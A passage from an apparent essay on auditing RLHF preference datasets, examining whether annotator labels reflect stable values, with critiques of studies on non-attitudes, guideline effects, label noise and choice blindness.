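Some audits use human labels other than preferences. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of human values from work in philosophy and ethics and used it to code texts from HH-RLHF. Five researchers held several rounds of discussion and practice coding, then independently coded the same 200 texts. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, well above any agreement found for unfiltered preference labels.

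The researchers and crowdworkers were answering different questions, so this doesn't show that researchers are better annotators. A coder decides which value a text expresses, such as information seeking or justice, and can consult the codebook, while a preference annotator decides which of two texts is better. Five people could all agree that one response expresses empathy and another expresses duty, but split three to two over which they would rather receive.

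The coding was a prescriptive task in Röttger and colleagues' terms. The high alpha shows that the team had learned to apply its categories in the same way. Another team with a different list of categories might have reached the same alpha but described the dataset quite differently.

The codes also don't measure preference by themselves. In the 6,501 texts coded by hand, information seeking accounted for 37 percent, wisdom or knowledge for 31 percent, and justice and rights for 3 percent. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier and applied it to 338,704 texts from HH-RLHF, including both chosen and rejected responses. A value can be common in such a collection because people often ask for information, even if annotators never favour that value.

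A codebook is more useful for marking attributes than for deciding which response should win. Coders who reliably identify empathy or refusal reduce errors in the attribute marks without changing which responses the annotators chose.

### What stricter guidelines do to disagreement

Developers who see 63 percent agreement often conclude that they need better guidelines, and sometimes they do. If half the annotators think "helpful" means complete and the other half think it means brief, defining the word will remove disagreement that had nothing to do with their tastes. Worked examples can also help annotators notice invented facts.

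Guidelines can raise agreement by replacing the annotators' judgement with the guideline author's. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer lists, 40 percent prefer prose, and random error reverses 15 percent of all labels. Lists will win 57 percent of the time, and two annotators will agree on 51 percent of pairs. The developer now adds a rule that lists are better, and everyone tries to follow it.

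| | Own judgement | Rule in favour of lists |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who prefer lists | 60% | 60% |
| Flip rate | 15% | 15% |
| Labels in favour of lists | 57% | 85% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 51% | 74.5% |

Agreement has risen by more than 23 points, although nobody has changed their mind or become more careful. An auditor who corrects the second set of labels for the flip rate will find unanimous support for lists. This result correctly describes what annotators meant to choose, but two in five of them prefer prose.

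Guidelines can raise agreement by clarifying what counts as hate speech for annotators who were unsure, or by leading annotators to apply a definition they disagree with. Röttger and colleagues' experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 21-point rise in agreement. Also asking the same annotators for their own view of each post would show how often they had labeled against it.

A developer may have good reasons to overrule annotators. A company that has decided its chatbot should refuse to help with fraud does not need to poll its contractors about it, and a hospital might not want crowd workers to decide how a chatbot describes drug doses. People can also read written rules and object to them, an advantage that Röttger and colleagues stress. But they can't do this when the rules stay in a vendor contract. Readers of the dataset then see high agreement and a label called "preference",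 and can't tell that a few employees decided the answer.

Better records would help auditors separate the effects of guidelines from annotators' own preferences. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes recording the guidelines that apply to each item along with the label. For preference pairs, an annotator could tick the guideline that decided the choice, or "my own judgement" if none did. An auditor could then calculate attribute effects separately for the two kinds of label. The own-judgement labels would cover only pairs that no guideline decided, so they could not show what annotators would have chosen where a guideline applied. To find that out, some annotators would need to label the same pairs without the guidelines.

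## Whether the labels record values

Suppose an audit finds that chosen responses express more sympathy than rejected ones. It is a short step to the conclusion that people value sympathy in a chatbot, but that step relies on six premises:

1. Each label reflects a judgement about the two responses.
2. The judgement is stable, so the annotator would repeat it on another day or under a different wording of the question.
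3. Sympathy itself influenced the judgement, and not something that tends to come with it.
4. Annotators judged by their own criteria.
5. The annotators resemble the people whom the conclusion is about.
6. The average describes someone.

The criteria may have come from the guidelines rather than the annotators, the annotators may be unrepresentative, and an average over groups that disagree may not represent anyone's view. The other three premises, about judgement, stability and influence, concern what happens when one person labels one pair, and a finished dataset usually contains very little evidence about them. A developer who only wants to predict what a reward model will learn does not need to assume any of the six premises.

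### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People sometimes answer a question without having an opinion on it. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude, an idea from Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply it to preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. As they recount, Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

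A non-attitude, where the annotator has no judgement to record, is different from a slip, where the label misrecords a judgement. Suppose annotators have a view on 60 percent of pairs and choose the more sympathetic response in 60 percent of those, but pick at random on the rest. The more sympathetic response will get 56 percent of the labels. It would also get 56 percent if annotators had a view on every pair, preferred the more sympathetic response in 60 percent of them, and slips reversed 20 percent of the labels. Correcting for a flip rate of 20 percent gives 60 percent in both cases. That figure is right for all pairs if the cause was slips, but only for the pairs annotators had a view on if the cause was non-attitudes.

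Other judgements are real when the annotator makes them but depend on how and when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of options and construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". An annotator comparing a brief answer with a thorough one might think first of brevity on one day and of thoroughness on another. This may partly explain why the annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often contradicted their own choices when they scored responses separately.

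Constructed preferences still carry some information. If an annotator would choose the thorough answer in 75 percent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that as a weak preference and consider it defensible to train on. They object to training a chatbot on choices that depend on the wording of the question or the order of the responses.

They write annotator a's response to an item x as r_a(x, c), where c stands for the conditions of asking, such as the time, the wording and the order. Most datasets record each response under only one set of conditions. With two sets, c₁ and c₂, an auditor can calculate the annotator's consistency over a set X of repeated items:

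$$\text{consistency}_a = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[ r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2) \right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the two answers match and zero when they don't, so the formula gives the share of items that received the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues treat low consistency over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and low consistency between wordings as a sign of constructed preferences.

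An annotator who chose between two responses by tossing a coin would score about 0.5 for consistency. An annotator who thought hard about two closely matched responses and was torn between them would score about the same, so a low score on difficult pairs doesn't prove that the annotator has no opinion. An annotator who always picks the response on the left would score 1 unless the order of the responses is switched between showings.

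### When annotators read "helpful" differently

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing for everyone who answers it. "Which response is more helpful?" may not, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They could then choose differently between two replies to someone who has just lost a job, even if all three would want the same reply themselves. A developer who mistook this for a difference in values might build a personalised chatbot, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

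Consistency checks can't detect when an annotator interprets a criterion differently from the auditor. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers next week, but the labels will record judgements of informativeness that the auditor takes to be judgements of helpfulness.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criterion. They also recommend differential item functioning analysis, a method from educational and psychological testing that checks whether people from different groups answer a particular question differently even when they are alike on the quality being measured. A simpler check for preference data would be to ask annotators which response is more informative, more supportive and more practical, and which they would rather receive. If they agree on all four but disagree about which is more "helpful",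 they probably interpret the word differently.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

In most preference datasets, no one rates the same response twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats among PRISM's slider ratings, which run from 1 to 100. They used an embedding model to find nearly identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs they found, 136 (20 percent) were inconsistent.

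In 71 of the 136 cases, the two responses were not identical, so the participant could have had a good reason to score them differently. Requiring the same prompt, response and model left 44 cases, in which the two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers read these 44 cases and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
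| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

They classified the "Hello" case as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would lead someone to rate an ordinary greeting at both ends of the scale. The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so they inferred that the participant had judged it by different criteria each time. A "measurement artifact" here is a score that suggests the participant misunderstood the task or had not read the reply.

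The 57 percent is a share of the 44 cases the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it doesn't describe all labels. Calculating a rate of inconsistency would also require the number of identical repeats that received similar scores.

The types are also the researchers' own interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. This split mostly follows from their rule, which reserves non-attitudes for content that gives nobody a plausible reason for a preference, although they take it as evidence that the types are meaningful. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

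PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some cases. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots that uses the dataset, only the opening message went to several models. The model the participant rated highest then wrote two replies to each later message, and the participant rated both. A model will sometimes write the same reply twice, especially to a simple message. In one published case, a participant discussing slavery asked whether to change the topic, then gave scores of 90 and 59 to identical replies at least two sentences long. Both replies probably answered the same message, because that exchange is unlikely to have occurred twice word for word.

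If participants saw two identical replies side by side, their different scores don't show that they changed their minds over time. They may have assumed the replies must differ, or moved one slider and neglected the other. Four of the nine published PRISM cases include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. This can't fully explain the "Hello" case, which has three scores.

Ratings can also change while preferences stay the same. Someone might score two responses 80 and 60 one day, then 50 and 30 the next, and still prefer the first. The PRISM figures therefore don't show how often preference labels would reverse. The repeated choices in conjoint surveys, which matched about 75 percent of the time, are closer to preference labelling, even though they concerned political candidates and housing.

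Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs. This figure is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20 percent, and seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that they used to check their results. That pool has about 31 pairs per annotator, but annotators held fewer than six conversations each on average, so most of the pairs are probably different replies to the same message, which a careful annotator should often score differently.

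### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The second dataset, *PluriHarms*, tests whether wording changes people's judgements. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write several thousand requests in 11 versions each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones, and had 100 people rate their harmfulness from 0 to 100. Two similar prompts may therefore have been written to differ in harmfulness.

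Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons between two scores from the same person. In 240 of them, or 36 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers judged four of the seven pairs, which accounted for 392 of the comparisons, not equivalent. In one of those pairs, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it records. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the annotator gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

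The three pairs they judged equivalent are a better test. Scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of the 281 comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 percent, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
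| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individuals changed their scores about as often for the app as for the reactor. The changes for the app cancelled out and moved the average by only a point, but more of those for the reactor went in the same direction, and the average differed by 15 points. An audit that averages thousands of labels can tolerate changes that cancel out, but collecting more labels won't remove a shift in the average. An auditor should therefore test whether rewording changes the average as well as individual answers.

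It is also debatable whether the reactor prompts are equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks how to maximise power output. A person without engineering knowledge could reasonably find the second less worrying, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a second opinion would strengthen the analysis. They also surveyed 15 people about two reworded pairs and found a statistically significant shift in one, but a sample that small adds little evidence.

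Other results from PluriHarms suggest that many of the ratings reflect real judgements. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits, including combinations of traits, explained about 7 percent of the variance in ratings. Safety models also predicted ratings better when adapted to individual annotators. Purely random answers would not be predictable, though some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to give high or low scores.

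### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

The most consequential claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing inconsistent annotators would reverse the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the annotator's scores}}$$

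A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Annotators with ratios above the median gave scores about 13 points lower, on average, than those below it, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just noise, because the less consistent annotators also judged more permissively.

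But the ratio doesn't measure whether annotators would repeat their judgements. An annotator who scores everything about children at 95 will have a low ratio for that theme, while one who distinguishes harmless questions from dangerous ones will have a higher one. Both might repeat their own scores exactly a week later. In a dataset designed to vary in harmfulness, the second annotator may be paying more attention to each prompt.

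Strict annotators also have less room to vary near the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's own variance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one annotator gives 11 prompts scores of 0, 10, 20, ..., 100, and the five most harmful prompts belong to the same theme. A stricter annotator scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The first annotator's ratio for the theme is 0.23 and the stricter one's is 0.03, because four of the five scores are now 100. The stricter annotator looks far more consistent, even though neither annotator has contradicted themselves.

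The 18.6 percent figure also appears to combine two different results. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most gave a score above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, but removing the inconsistent annotators accounts for only 17 of them, or 11 percent of all prompts.

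Even the 11 percent needs a baseline. So many of the prompts are borderline that removing a random half of the annotators would probably also reverse some verdicts. Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could deal with all of these problems, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate error rate for each annotator. They reply that the types of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but might keep a constructed preference and improve the question that produced it.

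A richer model could include some labels that carry no information and others that depend on wording, but one label per pair isn't enough data to tell them apart. The objection is therefore compatible with their main recommendation, to collect repeated and reworded items. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't account for errors that lean towards permissiveness, but their evidence for that lean is the doubtful inconsistency ratio.

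Another objection is that current practice works well enough because inconsistencies average out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this is true only of random inconsistencies. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency would produce better reward models, or how common these problems are in other datasets.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on versions of HH-RLHF with some labels randomly reversed. For the smaller of two models, reversing 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5 points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed. Developers who look only at accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of information.

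After Wu reversed half the labels, the labels no longer contained any information about preferences. The reward model's scores still tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). Higher scores for long answers therefore don't prove that annotators preferred them.

These results partly support the view that current practice works, since random errors leave most of a reward model's accuracy intact. They don't help anyone draw conclusions about values, because a useful chatbot can be trained on labels that record a mixture of opinions, guesses and reactions to wording.

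Inattention, though a simpler explanation, is unlikely to account for all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording. Inattention is still hard to rule out in any one case, since a bored participant and one with no opinion could each give "Hello" scores of 10 and 100. The distinction hardly matters for an audit of values, because neither person's scores reveal what they value.

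### Why responses about sustainability lose

Even stable, sincere judgements can mislead an auditor about which attribute influenced them. In Community Alignment, the response that emphasises sustainability more wins about 33 percent of the time, a 34-point penalty. Taken at face value, this suggests that the annotators care little about the environment, although 75 percent of them are in the political centre or on the left.

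That alone doesn't show what they think about the environment, but it limits how much political opposition could explain. If the remaining quarter of annotators supplied a quarter of the labels and always voted against responses about sustainability, while everyone else was indifferent, those responses would still win 37.5 percent of the time.

Movva and colleagues instead blamed irrelevance, based on fairly convincing examples. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another wanted to build a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Someone who cares a lot about the climate could still prefer a response that answered the question.

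Annotators are more likely to have disliked digressions than to have disliked the environment, technology or community themselves. The researchers produced the responses by prompting a model for diverse values, and a model prompted that way may bring up a value whether or not it suits the question. Responses that emphasised community or social ties also had a win rate 20 points lower than those that didn't, and for emphasis on technological solutions the win rate was 19 points lower. Responses that gave practical suggestions, without turning to ethical or systemic criticism, had a win rate 36 points higher.

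Irrelevance may not fully explain the sustainability penalty. Its size varies with annotators' politics and country, so their attitudes may affect how much an unwanted remark about the environment bothers them. Some annotators also seem to have liked environmental remarks in the right context. One explained a choice by noting that a response about a Barcelona restaurant mentioned local and sustainable ingredients.

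Movva and colleagues control for length, but this can't separate dislike of sustainability from dislike of irrelevance. They acknowledge that the attributes they find may not cause annotators' choices. An auditor could learn more from the same data by having people mark the prompts where environmental impact matters, such as requests for low-carbon travel, and estimating the penalty separately for those prompts. If it disappeared there, irrelevance would be the likely cause.

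### Can annotators explain their own choices?

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and 60.4 percent of the explanations matched a feature that was active for the pair of responses. For example, one annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, which matched a feature for lists.

This is evidence that the audit identified differences that annotators noticed, but not that it correctly identified what they wanted. Movva and colleagues told the language model that judged the matches to ignore direction, so an annotator's praise for a response because it discussed AI counted as a match for a feature describing responses that did not discuss AI. Explanations can also easily match by chance, since the match rate for inactive features was 33.3 percent.

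People's explanations for their choices may be wrong. Wu cites an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

Wu tested annotators' explanations more directly. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, and after some choices, the next page showed the response they had picked and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants noticed the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9 percent), a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

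| Participant's explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 (9.0%) |
| Described the response they had actually chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Described the response they had rejected | 42 (21.0%) |
| Too vague to tell | 71 (35.5%) |

One participant chose a response that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. When later shown a confused alternative that described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information", which can't have been the reason for the original choice.

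The 91 percent of swaps that went unreported are weaker evidence against stable preferences than they may seem. In 69 cases, participants described the response they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one, so many of them evidently remembered something about their choice. Only 21 percent of explanations clearly defended the rejected response. Participants also never saw the two responses together after the swap, so they could not compare them again. Wu did not ask them to choose a second time, which would have tested whether their preferences were stable.

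The experiment gives auditors good reason to be cautious about written explanations, particularly vague ones. An explanation is more useful if the annotator gives it before choosing, or if it correctly predicts the annotator's later choices. For example, if an annotator claims to value sustainability when it is relevant, their labels on new travel questions should reflect that.

### Evidence that would support a claim about values

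Repeating some items is the cheapest improvement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, preferably in another session and separated by at least 20 other items. By their estimate, adding 500 repeats to a project of 10,000 labels would cost $250 at 50 cents a label. For two-way choices, 500 repeats are enough to measure the whole group's consistency to within about 4 percentage points.

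They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to judge individual annotators, but this seems too few for two-way choices. If someone repeats their choices 75 percent of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 points. Developers who dropped annotators on that basis would remove many whose low scores were due to chance.

Rewording the question without changing what it asks can show whether a result depends on its phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a substitute for "Is this response helpful?", but not "accurate and complete" for "accurate", because "complete" adds a second criterion. If sustainability lost 34 points under one phrasing and 5 under another, an auditor should be reluctant to describe either figure as a measure of what people value.

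To find out whether an attribute itself influences choices, researchers need to vary it while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For sustainability, they could write two versions of the same answer, one with a sentence about environmental impact and one with a neutral sentence of the same length, and show them in random order. They would include prompts where the environment is relevant and prompts where it isn't. Detecting a 5-point departure from an even split would take about 780 labels for each kind of prompt, or about 3,000 if random error had reduced agreement to 63 percent.

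The sentence added to an edited response may sound awkward, and people may react to that sentence rather than to sustainability in general. Using many differently worded sentences reduces this risk.

Choices outside the labelling task would provide a stronger test. According to the survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on, genuine preferences predict what people do and fit with their related attitudes. Researchers could offer annotators a chatbot for their own use, with a setting that makes it consider environmental impact when relevant. If people whose labels favoured sustainability were more likely to turn the setting on and keep it on, the labels would have captured more than a reaction to two pieces of text.

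A preference can pass all these tests and still be one the person would reject on reflection. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that annotators may consistently favour a confident answer because they mistake confidence for accuracy. To check for this, researchers could show annotators which statements were false and let them choose again. Those who switched to the more cautious answer had probably valued accuracy from the start, even though their original labels favoured confidence.
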